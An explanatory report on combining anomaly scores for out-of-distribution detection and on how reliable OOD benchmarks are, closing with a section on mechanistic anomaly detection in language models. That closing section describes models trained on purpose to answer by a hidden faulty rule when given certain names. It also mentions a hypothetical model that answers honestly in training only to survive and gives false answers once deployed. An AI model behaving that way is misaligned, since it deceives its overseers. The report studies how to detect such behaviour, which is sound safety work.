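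Fisher's method uses the logarithm of each p-value. If the p-value is just the share of reference scores above an input's score, it can be zero. Its logarithm would then be infinite, and one extreme score would decide the result regardless of the others. The conformal formula avoids this by adding one to the count of higher reference scores.

### Scores that repeat each other

The formulas for Fisher's and Stouffer's methods assume independent scores, but the scores are rarely independent because they all describe the same input. For example, a normal but slightly odd X-ray tends to look odd by several measures.

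As an extreme case, suppose three scores are exact copies of each other, so all three p-values equal p. Fisher's statistic is then −6 ln p. For a 1% false-alarm rate, the chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom gives a threshold of 16.81, which the statistic exceeds whenever p is below 0.061. Because it counts the same evidence three times, the detector flags 6.1% of normal inputs instead of 1%.

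When three scores are copies of one another, Bonferroni at a nominal 5% flags only 1.67% of normal inputs, so it misses OOD inputs that it could have caught. Benjamini–Hochberg flags exactly 5% in this case, but other kinds of dependence can push its rate above 5%. Benjamini and Yekutieli's modified version keeps the rate within the nominal level under any dependence by dividing every p-value limit by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K, where K is the number of scores. For three scores at 5%, the limits fall to 0.9%, 1.8% and 2.7%, so an input with p-values of 3%, 3% and 4%, which Benjamini–Hochberg flags, is no longer flagged.

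Brown's method corrects Fisher's method for dependence between the scores. It estimates the mean E and variance V of Fisher's statistic on normal reference inputs, then replaces the usual distribution with a chi-squared distribution that has 2E²/V degrees of freedom, multiplied by V/(2E). For three independent scores, E is 6 and V is 12, which leaves Fisher's method unchanged. For three copies of the same score, E is still 6 but V is 36, so the correction uses two degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 3. This is the exact distribution of Fisher's statistic for three copies, −6 ln p, so the false-alarm rate returns to 1%.

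Hartung's method does the same for Stouffer's by estimating the average correlation ρ between the converted scores. With equal weights, it divides the sum of the scores by √(K(1 − ρ) + K²ρ) instead of √K. If ρ is 0.5, the combined p-value for the first input in the table rises from 0.020 to 0.073, so a 5% test no longer flags that input.

A developer with enough normal data can avoid these formulas by treating the combined statistic as another anomaly score. Its rank among normal examples that were not used to calculate the individual p-values gives a valid p-value, however the individual p-values depend on each other.

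None of these corrections to Fisher's or Stouffer's method improves the ranking of inputs. As Dadalto and colleagues note, Brown's method leaves the AUROC unchanged and changes only the threshold. If three of four scores are weak and nearly identical, they still outweigh a good fourth score. Choosing scores that measure different things avoids this problem.

### Combining many scores from one network

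The main test of Fisher's method with Brown's correction is Dadalto and colleagues' Combine and Conquer, the 14-score experiment on ImageNet. The combined score had an average AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.884 for the best single score, MaxCos, which measures how closely an input's features point in the direction of a class.

An average gain of 0.014 is small, and single scores often did better than Fisher's method on particular OOD sets. On SSB-Hard, whose classes are close to ImageNet's, the relative Mahalanobis distance reached 0.782, compared with 0.758 for Fisher's method. On textures, MaxCos reached 0.984, compared with 0.964 for Fisher's method. But MaxCos fell to 0.696 on SSB-Hard, and the relative Mahalanobis distance fell to 0.827 on textures. Fisher's method stayed among the top four methods on every set.

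Results on a second network strengthen the case for combining scores to protect against choosing a poor one. On the ResNet-50, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance was the worst of the 14 scores, with an average of 0.696. On a large vision transformer, an image network with a different architecture, it was the best at 0.968, slightly ahead of the combination at 0.961. A developer who chose Mahalanobis based on the transformer results and used it on the ResNet would have scored about 0.20 lower than with the combination.

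The combined score also did well in tests on batches of images. Dadalto and colleagues grouped images into windows of three and tried to distinguish normal windows from shifted ones. For windows of new classes, Fisher's method had an AUROC of 0.957 and MaxCos had 0.955. For known classes in unfamiliar styles, such as cartoons and origami, Fisher's method had 0.943 and MaxCos had 0.922.

In another test, a stream of images was gradually corrupted with noise, blur and similar changes. The moving average of the combined score had an average correlation of 0.96 with the classifier's accuracy. Maximum softmax probability did equally well, although it was among the weaker scores for detecting new classes.

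### A guarantee under any dependence

Magesh and colleagues use the version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows any dependence, and make it slightly stricter to account for the finite reference set. Their limit for the k-th smallest p-value is

kα / (K(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)).

If the reference set is large enough for the chosen ε, the false-alarm rate is at most α with probability at least 1 − δ. Bates and colleagues give the same kind of guarantee for single p-values. A smaller ε makes the test more sensitive but requires a larger reference set of normal examples.

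The guarantee requires strict limits when there are many scores. With 11 scores, α = 10% and ε = 1, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.15% to trigger a flag on its own, which is impossible with fewer than 664 reference images. Bonferroni with the same ε allows 0.45%, and its guarantee also holds under any dependence between the scores. The procedure's limits become looser than Bonferroni's only when at least four of the 11 scores are unusual together, so the added complexity helps only if several scores respond to the same anomaly.

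Magesh and colleagues tested the procedure with CIFAR-10 as normal data and 5,000 reference images. They combined 11 scores from a ResNet34 network:

- five Mahalanobis distances from different layers;
- five Gram scores, which check whether correlations between a layer's features stay within the range seen in training;
- the energy score.

The table gives the percentage of OOD images detected at a 10% false-alarm rate. LSUN and iSUN are collections of scenes.

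| Method | SVHN | ImageNet | LSUN | iSUN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 73.2 | 76.8 | 81.2 | 80.1 |
| Mahalanobis, one layer | 82.8 | 85.5 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| Mahalanobis, five layers combined | 87.9 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 97.2 |
| Gram, summed over layers | 96.0 | 92.3 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| Vote of at least half of 11 scores | 81.1 | 86.5 | 91.3 | 89.2 |
| All 11 scores, multiple testing | 97.1 | 97.0 | 98.0 | 97.7 |

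The full combination was best or almost best everywhere, and its results varied much less between OOD sets than those of any single score. Voting lost most of this advantage. Different layers respond to different images, so an OOD image may have too few unusual scores for a majority. For example, the Mahalanobis distance in the fourth layer often detected house numbers but was less useful for scenes, while the distances in the second, third and fifth layers showed the reverse pattern.

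Much of the gain comes from using more layers rather than from mixing types of score. On three of the four OOD sets, combining the five Mahalanobis distances did about as well as combining all 11 scores. Adding the other types of score clearly helped only on house numbers, where it raised detection from 87.9% to 97.1%.

Bonferroni did nearly as well on this network, with detection rates between 95.9% and 97.0%. The largest gap in any of the paper's comparisons was about 3.5 percentage points. Bonferroni may still be the better choice for a small team because it is easier to explain and check.

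Combining scores doesn't always improve detection. With CIFAR-100 as normal data and a DenseNet classifier, the Gram score alone detected 77.9% of house numbers, while the Gram and Mahalanobis scores combined detected 70.8%. The Mahalanobis score alone detected only 62.2%, and including it made the test for every other score stricter.

### Combining one score across several networks

*Boosting Out-of-Distribution Detection with Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Xue, He and colleagues, 2022) combines networks instead of types of score. Its method, ZODE, calculates the same anomaly score with each of several existing networks and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values.

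On CIFAR-10, seven networks using nearest-neighbour distance had a mean FPR95 of 3.8% over five OOD sets, against 11.0% for the best single network. On CIFAR-100, the near-OOD set, FPR95 fell from 38.8% to 18.3%. With five networks trained for ImageNet, FPR95 fell from 36.5% to 28.1%. The type of score still matters a great deal, since seven networks using maximum softmax probability had a mean FPR95 of 37.1% on the CIFAR-10 benchmark, far worse than one good network using distance.

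The benefit on ImageNet is probably somewhat smaller than reported, because for four of the five networks Xue and colleagues chose the number of neighbours that gave the lowest FPR. A hospital couldn't make that choice without OOD examples.

They also prove that the false-alarm rate stays at or below the target if the networks' scores are independent. The printed proof contains an error, since its formula gives a probability of 1.85 for two networks and a 5% target. The result still holds because it follows from a theorem Simes published in 1986. The independence assumption is a bigger weakness, because networks trained on the same images seldom produce independent scores.

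Xue and colleagues' comparison of combination rules shows how far the seven CIFAR-10 networks are from being independent. Each network had its own threshold, set for a 5% false alarm rate.

| Rule | Normal images flagged | OOD images missed | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any p-value below 5% | 30.1% | 0.2% | 0.9878 |
| More than half below 5% | 0.4% | 4.8% | 0.9989 |
| Average p-value below 5% | 0.0% | 27.9% | 0.9998 |
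| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5.0% | 3.8% | 0.9912 |

The "any" rule flagged 30.1% of normal images, almost exactly the 30.2% expected from seven independent tests. But 0.36% of normal images were flagged by more than half of the networks, about 19 times the rate expected under independence. Most false alarms came from only one network, while a small group of unusual normal images triggered false alarms in several. On ImageNet, the "any" rule with five networks flagged 11.5% of normal images, far below the 22.6% expected from independent tests, so those networks shared more of their false alarms.

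Xue and colleagues prefer Benjamini–Hochberg because it comes closest to the 5% target. That seems a weak reason, since the threshold can be adjusted. Voting missed only one percentage point more of the OOD images than Benjamini–Hochberg and produced about a fourteenth as many false alarms. Averaging flagged no normal images at this threshold, so a developer could raise the threshold to catch more OOD images. Averaging also had the highest AUROC.

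On ImageNet the order changed, with Benjamini–Hochberg reaching an AUROC of 0.940, voting 0.935 and averaging 0.932. The results on texture images may explain this. Alone, two of the five networks detected textures fairly well, but the other three each missed about 40% of them. Averaging diluted the evidence from the better two and reached an AUROC of 0.936 on textures, compared with 0.989 for Benjamini–Hochberg. Benjamini–Hochberg is suited to cases where only one or two networks may detect the problem, while averaging works for networks that tend to respond together.

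### Generative models and time series

The same rules apply to detectors that don't use a classifier. *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests* (Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues, 2022) uses generative models, which learn how probable each possible input is. Detecting OOD inputs by their low probability can fail badly. One model trained on pictures of clothing gave nearly all handwritten digits a higher probability than the clothing, which resulted in an AUROC of 0.076.

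Two other scores replace raw probability. The typicality score measures how far an input's log-probability lies above or below the average for normal inputs. The score statistic measures how strongly the model's parameters would have to change to fit the input better.

The score statistic and the typicality score complement each other. For example, suppose normal inputs have 100 independent features, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An input whose features are all exactly 0 is the most probable one, so its score statistic is zero and doesn't flag it as anomalous. But normal inputs almost never lie so close to the centre, so its typicality score is about seven standard deviations from the usual level.

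Typicality does not detect a pair of inputs whose features are all positive but otherwise normal in size, because each input is as far from the centre as usual. The score statistic adds the two inputs together, and because they point the same way, it is about 4.5 standard deviations above normal.

Bergamin and colleagues combined the two scores with Fisher's method. For one model of clothing images, the combined statistic closely followed the distribution expected from independent scores, so no correction was needed. The table gives AUROCs for three of their tests.

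| Normal and OOD data | Model | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing and digits | PixelCNN++ with dropout | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 |
| Clothing and digits | Glow with RMSProp | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers | Hierarchical autoencoder | 0.868 | 0.734 | 0.860 |

Combining two useful scores clearly helped in the first row. In the second row, typicality was slightly worse than chance, and including it lowered the result by 0.05. With CIFAR-10 and house numbers, the combination beat the better single score for three of five models. On the harder task of separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, where the single scores were weak, the combination never rose above 0.59.

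For time series, the p-values can come from several views of one recording. *CODiT* (Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues, 2022) aims to detect short sequences that look normal frame by frame but not as a whole, such as those from a camera that keeps repeating one image or from a skidding car. It trains a network on normal sequences to recognise which change has been made to a sequence: doubling its speed, shuffling it, reversing it or reversing its second half. A large error on a new sequence suggests that its order in time is unfamiliar.

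One change may make an abnormal sequence look normal, but several are less likely to. CODiT therefore applies several randomly chosen changes, calculates a p-value for each and combines the p-values with Fisher's method. Besides video, Kaur and colleagues apply CODiT to walking patterns, treating those of healthy people as normal and those of people with neurodegenerative diseases, such as Parkinson's, as OOD.

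The bound on the false-alarm rate requires independent p-values. Choosing the changes independently doesn't ensure this, because all the p-values are computed from the same sequence. A normal but noisy recording could produce large errors after every change, and Fisher's method would then count the same noise several times. It is safer to set the final threshold using combined scores from separate normal recordings.

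### Learning the combination from known anomalies

All the methods so far treat the scores equally because they assume no OOD examples are available. If a developer has labelled examples, a supervised model can learn how much weight to give each score. *COOD* (2024) trains such a model to combine several OOD measures into one for species recognition. The simplest such model is a logistic regression, which multiplies each score by a learned weight and turns the total into a probability that the input is OOD.

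Dadalto and colleagues' experiment suggests how much labels could help. They tried every subset of the 14 scores and used the OOD labels to find the best ones. The best subset of four had an average AUROC of 0.914, compared with 0.898 for all 14. On the difficult SSB-Hard set, the best four reached 0.797, compared with 0.758. These gains are upper limits, because the team chose the best of 1,001 possible subsets of four using the same OOD data it tested them on.

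The same experiment shows the danger of tuning the combination on one kind of anomaly. None of the four best scores for SSB-Hard was among the four best for SSB-Easy, whose classes are far from ImageNet's. A developer who tuned the combination on one dataset would have discarded all four of the scores that worked best on the other.

If the hospital trains the chest classifier's combined score on labelled fractures, it will probably give weight to softmax confidence and ignore feature distance, which barely separated fractures from normal images in Berger and colleagues' tests. But feature distance was the score that detected knees and other body parts. The trained detector would be better at finding fractures but might miss images of knees.

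A developer can also build a combination by hand, using published results to choose the parts. *Multi-Method Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports an average FPR95 of 27.57% on ImageNet for a score of this type. This figure is directly comparable with ZODE's 28.1% only if the networks and OOD sets are the same. Hand-built rules also depend on known anomalies, because their designers usually choose parts that did well on familiar benchmarks.

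Labelled examples help most when the hospital expects the same anomalies to return, such as a known scanner fault or a condition it deliberately left out of training. To check whether a learned combination has become too specialised, the hospital can leave one type of anomaly out of the labelled data and test the detector on that type.

The hospital can also split its false-alarm allowance, for example by giving the learned combination a 4% rate and a separate test of feature distance 1%. The total false-alarm rate can't exceed 5%, and the distance test would still flag an image far from everything in the reference, even if the learned combination had stopped using distance.

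## How much do benchmark results say about detection in use?

Most of the detection figures so far come from benchmarks, in which researchers treat one dataset as normal and several others as OOD, then measure how well a score separates them. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) notes that researchers commonly fix both the normal and the OOD data before they compare methods. A hospital can't do this because it doesn't know which unfamiliar X-rays will arrive, how many there will be, or how much its normal X-rays will change.

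### How OpenOOD builds a test

*OpenOOD v1.5* compares nearly 40 methods under the same rules. Its largest test uses ImageNet-1K, which has 1,000 classes, as normal data:

1. Take a classifier already trained on ImageNet.
2. Set aside 45,000 other ImageNet images for the final test and 5,000 for choosing settings.
3. Take 1,763 images from OpenImage-O, a varied set of objects, as OOD examples for choosing settings.
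4. Keep the settings that give the best AUROC on the images from steps 2 and 3 that are for choosing settings.
5. Calculate the final AUROC on the 45,000 normal images and five OOD sets.

On ImageNet, the near-OOD sets are SSB-Hard and NINCO, and the far-OOD sets are iNaturalist, Textures and the rest of OpenImage-O. ImageNet has so many normal classes that the OpenOOD team couldn't easily sort the OOD sets by meaning, so it used "near" for the sets on which existing detectors did worse.

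The table gives AUROCs for four scores. ASH removes much of a late layer's output and simplifies the rest before scoring an image.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

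ASH was far worse than plain softmax on CIFAR-10 but had the best results in the main ImageNet comparison. It performed much worse when the team replaced the ResNet-50 classifier with a vision transformer. The team concludes that no single method is best in every setting. It maintains an online leaderboard and plans a second version that adds object detection, image segmentation and language tasks.

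Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a mathematical reason not to expect one score to do best on every test. When a new score replaces an old one, the change in AUROC is the share of pairs of normal and OOD inputs whose order it corrects minus the share it puts in the wrong order. If the two scores rank two inputs in opposite orders, the old score does better on a test where normal inputs resemble the one it ranks as more normal and OOD inputs resemble the other. The proof allows any OOD data, however artificial, so it doesn't rule out a score that does best on everything a hospital is likely to meet.

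### Results change with the type of shift

The OpenOOD team also ran a "full-spectrum" test, which counts images of known classes as normal even if they are blurred, have an unusual style or come from a different source. On near-OOD data, the AUROC of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. For maximum softmax probability, it fell from 0.760 to 0.608. The detectors were flagging familiar objects that only looked different. In the same way, a detector for chest images might flag every image from a new scanner.

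*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2024) introduces BROAD, a benchmark that covers five kinds of shift with 12 datasets. ImageNet-1K is again the normal data. The five kinds are new classes, adversarial images (altered slightly to fool a classifier), computer-generated images, corrupted images, and photographs of two known objects, for which no single label is correct. The table gives AUROCs on a vision transformer.

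| Score | New classes | Adversarial | Generated | Corrupted | Two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.906 | 0.585 | 0.648 | 0.786 | 0.719 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.974 | 0.748 | 0.690 | 0.833 | 0.634 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.892 | 0.856 | 0.725 | 0.956 | 0.261 |
| Mixture model of eight scores | 0.950 | 0.827 | 0.785 | 0.928 | 0.733 |

A developer who tested only on new classes would choose the last-layer Mahalanobis distance and get mediocre results on photographs of two objects. Averaging the distance over all layers helps detect corruption but gives the two-object photographs lower anomaly scores than ordinary ones. Results also depend on the network, since last-layer Mahalanobis had the best average of any single score on the transformer (0.776) but the third-worst on a ResNet-50 (0.622).

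The mixture model learns which combinations of scores are typical of normal images, and it raised the transformer average to 0.844. On the ResNet-50, Guille-Escuret and colleagues report a gain of about 4 percentage points over the best single score, but in their results one single score reaches 0.719 and the best mixture reaches 0.739, a gain of only 2 points.

A detector that flags a badly blurred photograph of a dog scores higher on BROAD, which counts the photograph as OOD, and lower on the full-spectrum test, which counts it as normal. Which result applies depends on what the hospital counts as normal.

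### A good ranking can come with a late alarm

AUROC also doesn't measure how quickly a detector responds. Mittag and colleagues recorded how many steps each detector took to raise an alarm after a fault in their simulated lunar lander. If a detector raised no alarm, they counted 334 steps, the length of the rest of the flight.

| Detector | Mean AUROC | Mean delay in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 272 |
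| Statistics of recent time windows | 0.839 | 49 |
| Kernel density (rarity of the state) | 0.730 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.720 | 132 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence (how fast similar flights separate) | 0.539 | 262 |
| Cumulative sum of deviations | 0.495 | 146 |

The detector with the best AUROC was the slowest to raise an alarm. When the fault exaggerated the lander's movements, it took 297 steps, while the time-window detector took 27 and had almost the same AUROC (0.899 against 0.927). However, the best detector's threshold was the highest score on held-out normal flights, while most other detectors used a high percentile. The delays therefore reflect different false-alarm rates as well as different scores, and a lower threshold might have made the best detector much faster.

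Mittag and colleagues also found that the usual way of scoring time series, comparing scores before and after a fault, can make a detector look better than it is. Lyapunov divergence had an AUROC of 0.901 by this method, but the same calculation gave 0.812 on flights with no fault, because the score rises during any flight. When they compared faulty and normal flights at the same moment, the AUROC fell to 0.539. A hospital could make the same mistake if it collected its normal X-rays in January and its fracture X-rays in June, because a detector could then score well by detecting a change in the scanner.

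Mittag and colleagues present these results as a demonstration of the benchmark rather than a reliable ranking, because there are only 20 flights per fault.

### Errors in the tests themselves

Some "OOD" test images contain objects from the normal classes. In response, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein made NINCO in 2023, choosing its 5,879 images by hand. For the CIFAR benchmarks, the OpenOOD team removed 1,203 overlapping images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from a collection of scenes.

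Such errors can make a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose 20% of the OOD images really show normal objects. A perfect detector ranks the other 80% above every normal image but can't separate the mislabelled ones from normal images, so its AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Its FPR95 is 19%, because it correctly accepts 95% of the mislabelled images. A worse detector that wrongly flagged more of them would appear better.

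Other test sets are too easy. *OpenOOD v1.5* leaves out resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet because resizing left visible traces, which a detector can find without recognising anything about the objects. The large improvement that Vyas and colleagues reported on resized photographs therefore probably deserves some caution. ImageNet-O is biased towards hard images, since they already fool a ResNet. BROAD includes ImageNet-O among the new classes, which may partly explain why softmax scored only 0.673 on them with a ResNet-50.

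Information about the test data can also leak into the detector. Researchers tuned several well-known methods on the same OOD images they later used for testing. In the first version of OpenOOD, the OOD images for training shared classes with those for testing, which turned the task into ordinary classification. Separate validation data help but don't guarantee that a result will carry over. In Wang and Xiao's experiments, a rule raised AUROC on held-out validation data but, with the same settings, lowered it on the target benchmarks.

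FPR95 figures aren't always comparable either. *OpenOOD v1.5* treats OOD images as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of normal images flagged when the detector catches 95% of OOD images, rather than the share of OOD images missed.

### Do the scores answer the right question?

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues argue that having unusual features or getting an unsure prediction is not the same as coming from another distribution. Better test sets would not remove this objection. They show the difference with experiments on both kinds of score.

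Researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, because nothing in training had required the network to distinguish cats from dogs. With ImageNet networks, they used labelled OOD images to find the features that best separated OOD images from normal ones. This raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But in their example, the features that helped with one OOD set made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them in advance.

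The classifiers had low confidence on normal photographs with several correct labels, and softmax scores separated these from OOD images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were as confident on striped textures as on normal images. Across 14 models, softmax and similar scores missed more than 60% of OOD images on average at the usual 95% threshold.

Adding a softmax score to a Mahalanobis score helped some models detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other OOD sets. The objection also applies to ensembles. Unlimited normal data would remove all uncertainty about which model is right, but fractures would still exist. In a small experiment with three classes, detection did get worse as the training set grew.

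Modelling the normal data more accurately doesn't solve the problem. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input x is OOD depend on

p(x | OOD) / p(x | normal),

and normal data determine only the denominator. Suppose normal inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with standard deviation 1. A model that fits the normal data exactly treats distance from 0 as unusual and has an AUROC of 0.855. A badly wrong model, centred far below 0, treats every larger number as more unusual and reaches 0.921.

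A hospital needs to know whether to trust a diagnosis, and the classifier's uncertainty is relevant to that. It seldom needs to know which distribution the X-ray came from. Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that methods that were relatively good at detecting corrupted or adversarial images were also relatively good at detecting images the classifier got wrong, but all of those images belonged to known classes. If a classifier has no class for fractures, any diagnosis it gives for one is wrong, and a method based on uncertainty will miss the error whenever the classifier is confident.

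A developer can also measure distance with features from a network trained on much broader data. Li, Lu and colleagues accept that pre-training on many classes generally helps. DINOv2 is a network pre-trained on a large collection of unlabeled images. In the OpenOOD tests, a classifier built on it beat one trained only on ImageNet in every OOD comparison.

Broad pre-training doesn't remove the problem. Even with the largest DINOv2 network, a linear classifier trained on both normal and OOD features had an error of more than 5% on a difficult set. Li, Lu and colleagues call this error irreducible. That goes too far, because a nonlinear detector might separate features that a linear one can't. Their objection refutes the claim that a detector will recognise anything unfamiliar. A detector may still catch many of the cases a hospital cares about, but the hospital has to test whether it does.

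### When detection is learnable at all

*Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) defines the task as learnable if, as normal training examples accumulate, an algorithm's error approaches the lowest that its family of models can achieve, whatever the OOD inputs turn out to be. The paper proves that no algorithm can do this if OOD inputs may be anything, including inputs that overlap with normal ones.

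For example, suppose half the inputs at each of two hospitals are OOD, and 10% of normal X-rays fall in some region R. At hospital A, every OOD input also falls in R, so the best detector flags R and is wrong on 5% of all inputs. At hospital B, every OOD input lies far from all normal ones, so the best detector accepts R and makes no errors. Both hospitals have the same normal data, so an algorithm trained only on those data must treat R the same way at both. Flagging R causes avoidable errors on 5% of inputs at hospital B, while accepting R misses every OOD input at hospital A.

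Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which OOD detection is learnable. In one case, normal and OOD inputs never overlap, the number of possible inputs is finite, and the family of models is rich enough to represent practically any division between the two groups. Digital images are finite in number, but there are so many that the result gives little assurance about training sets of realistic size.

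*OpenOOD v1.5* also excludes overlap in its formal definition of OOD, which requires normal inputs to be vanishingly rare wherever OOD inputs are common. Images of fractures may meet that condition even if the features the network extracts from them do not.

### Most flags are wrong when OOD inputs are rare

Suppose a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of normal ones, and one input in 1,000 is OOD. Among a million inputs, 1,000 are OOD and the detector catches 950. It also flags 49,950 of the 999,000 normal inputs. Only 950 of the 50,900 flags, or 1.9%, are correct.

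In general, if π is the share of inputs that are OOD, D the detection rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of flags that are correct = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

A benchmark doesn't show this because so many of its inputs are OOD. On OpenOOD's 45,000 normal ImageNet images and the 49,000 images in SSB-Hard, 95% of the same detector's flags would be correct, although its AUROC would be the same in both situations.

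A flagged input is still 19 times as likely to be OOD as an average one. At 1,000 X-rays a week, the hospital would review about 50 normal images for each unfamiliar one it found. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.095% with no loss of detection. Few of the results in this report come from thresholds nearly that strict. Checking such a rate also takes a lot of normal data. Even 3,000 normal images without a false alarm would be barely enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 0.1%.

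### What a test would need to report

To predict performance in use, a test should set its threshold on normal data alone and then report:

- the detection rate for each kind of OOD input separately, including at least one kind that played no part in designing or tuning the detector;
- the false-alarm rate on ordinary normal inputs, and separately on legitimate inputs that look different, such as images from a new scanner;
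- the expected number of flags per week and the share that would be correct, at a stated frequency of OOD inputs;
- the delay before an alarm, if inputs arrive as a stream;
- the variation between training runs, and every dataset that influenced the choice of settings.

A hospital can measure some of this itself by running the detector on incoming X-rays for a few weeks without acting on its flags. At 1,000 X-rays a week, that gives a good estimate of the false-alarm rate at a 5% threshold. But if one input in 1,000 is OOD, the trial will include too few OOD inputs to estimate the detection rate well, since collecting 100 would take nearly two years. The hospital has to estimate the detection rate on substitutes, such as known conditions it left out of training, and the estimate is reliable only to the extent that these resemble the conditions that eventually arrive.

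## Can the method detect a language model that reaches its answer in an unusual way?

The anomalies discussed so far are unusual inputs, but a model can also process an ordinary input in an unusual way and still give an answer that looks fine. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect such cases. Its reference set, called the trusted set, contains inputs on which researchers are confident that the model behaves normally. The detector compares the model's internal activity on a new input with its activity on the trusted set, and flags the answer if it seems to have a different internal cause.

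### The diamond in the vault

Paul Christiano proposed the idea in 2022, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding information that a model has computed but does not output. In his example, a model predicts what cameras will show of a diamond in a vault. In every trusted example, the diamond stays on camera because it stays in the vault. Then a robber swaps it for a replica between two frames. An accurate model predicts the same images as before, so its output does not show the theft. But the prediction now depends on the replica, and Christiano hoped a detector could find this difference inside the model.

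An unusual input and an unusual process can occur separately. A vault under strange lighting is an unusual input, but the model may predict the diamond's position in the usual way. A robbery may start from an ordinary scene. Christiano's definition of an anomaly depends on how the model handles the input, not on how strange the input looks. He suggested that a detector based on this definition might also catch a model that gives honest answers during training only because this helps it survive, and gives false ones later.

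The hard part is defining a "reason" for an output. Christiano's plan needed a formal notion of explanation, which the Center did not yet have. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Erik Jenner and colleagues write that there is no generally accepted definition of an anomalous mechanism. As a practical substitute, they work with a model, a set of trusted inputs, and a set of untrusted inputs that may be normal or anomalous.

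To test a detector, researchers need to know which inputs are anomalous, so they usually train a second behavior into a model deliberately. Jenner and colleagues warn that such tests may be poor substitutes for real cases. The main worry is a model that starts misbehaving only once it is in use, though nobody trained it to.

### Models with two ways of answering

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced one such test. Each prompt names a character, and the "quirky" model learns to answer correctly for Alice and to follow a faulty rule for Bob. In the addition task, Bob adds one to the first digit of every sum, so he accepts 12 + 14 = 36. Both characters reject 12 + 14 = 50, so the model gives the same correct answer in two different ways, depending on the character. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to catch this kind of difference.

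The first detector did well, with an average AUROC of 0.95 according to EleutherAI, the non-profit research group behind the test. But it could succeed just by detecting that the name "Alice" was missing from a prompt.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, made this shortcut harder to use. They gave the model 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like names. The trusted set contained only the easiest quarter of the questions, with four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter, with 12 other names of each kind. Detection became harder, or at least no easier, on every task except modular addition (addition that wraps round at a fixed number).

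They fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B v0.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, and compared several kinds of internal feature:

- Activations are the numbers that one layer of the model passes to the next.
- Attribution features estimate how much the balance between "Yes" and "No" would change if the output of one part of the model were replaced, for example by its average.
- Probe-shift features use a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the model's answer from one layer's activations. They estimate how much similar replacements would disturb its prediction.

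They scored these features with the Mahalanobis distance from the trusted mean and with the local outlier factor, which compares how sparsely trusted examples surround an input with how sparsely they surround its nearest neighbours. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions, averaged over tasks.

| Features | Score | Mistral | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
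| Activations | Local outlier factor | 0.846 | 0.762 |
| Activations | Mahalanobis | 0.816 | 0.741 |
| Attribution | Local outlier factor | 0.850 | 0.730 |
| Attribution | Mahalanobis | 0.827 | 0.639 |
| Probe shift | Local outlier factor | 0.852 | 0.737 |
| Probe shift | Mahalanobis | 0.846 | 0.652 |

Two other approaches did worse on Mistral. One measured how much an answer changed when the question was rephrased, and it did no better than chance (0.506). The other, a probe trained to tell common misconceptions from true statements, reached 0.642.

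The detectors did not depend on wrong answers. With the local outlier factor on Mistral's activations, the AUROC was 0.841 on questions where Alice and Bob agree and 0.807 on those where they disagree. This is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the detector found the faulty rule. The model has to recognise a Bob-like name before it can apply Bob's rule, and the detector may be responding to that recognition.

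### Good results on arithmetic, mixed results elsewhere

Results vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the average AUROC over all detectors and the AUROC of the best one. The "best" figures are optimistic because the best detector was chosen after the test.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five arithmetic tasks | 0.864–0.962 | 0.976–1.000 | 0.890–0.971 | 1.000 |
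| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| City hemispheres | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.529 | 0.558 |
| Sentiment | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |
| Science questions | 0.524 | 0.642 | 0.415 | 0.572 |

Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector is effective across all models and tasks. They think the methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but not yet in high-stakes settings.

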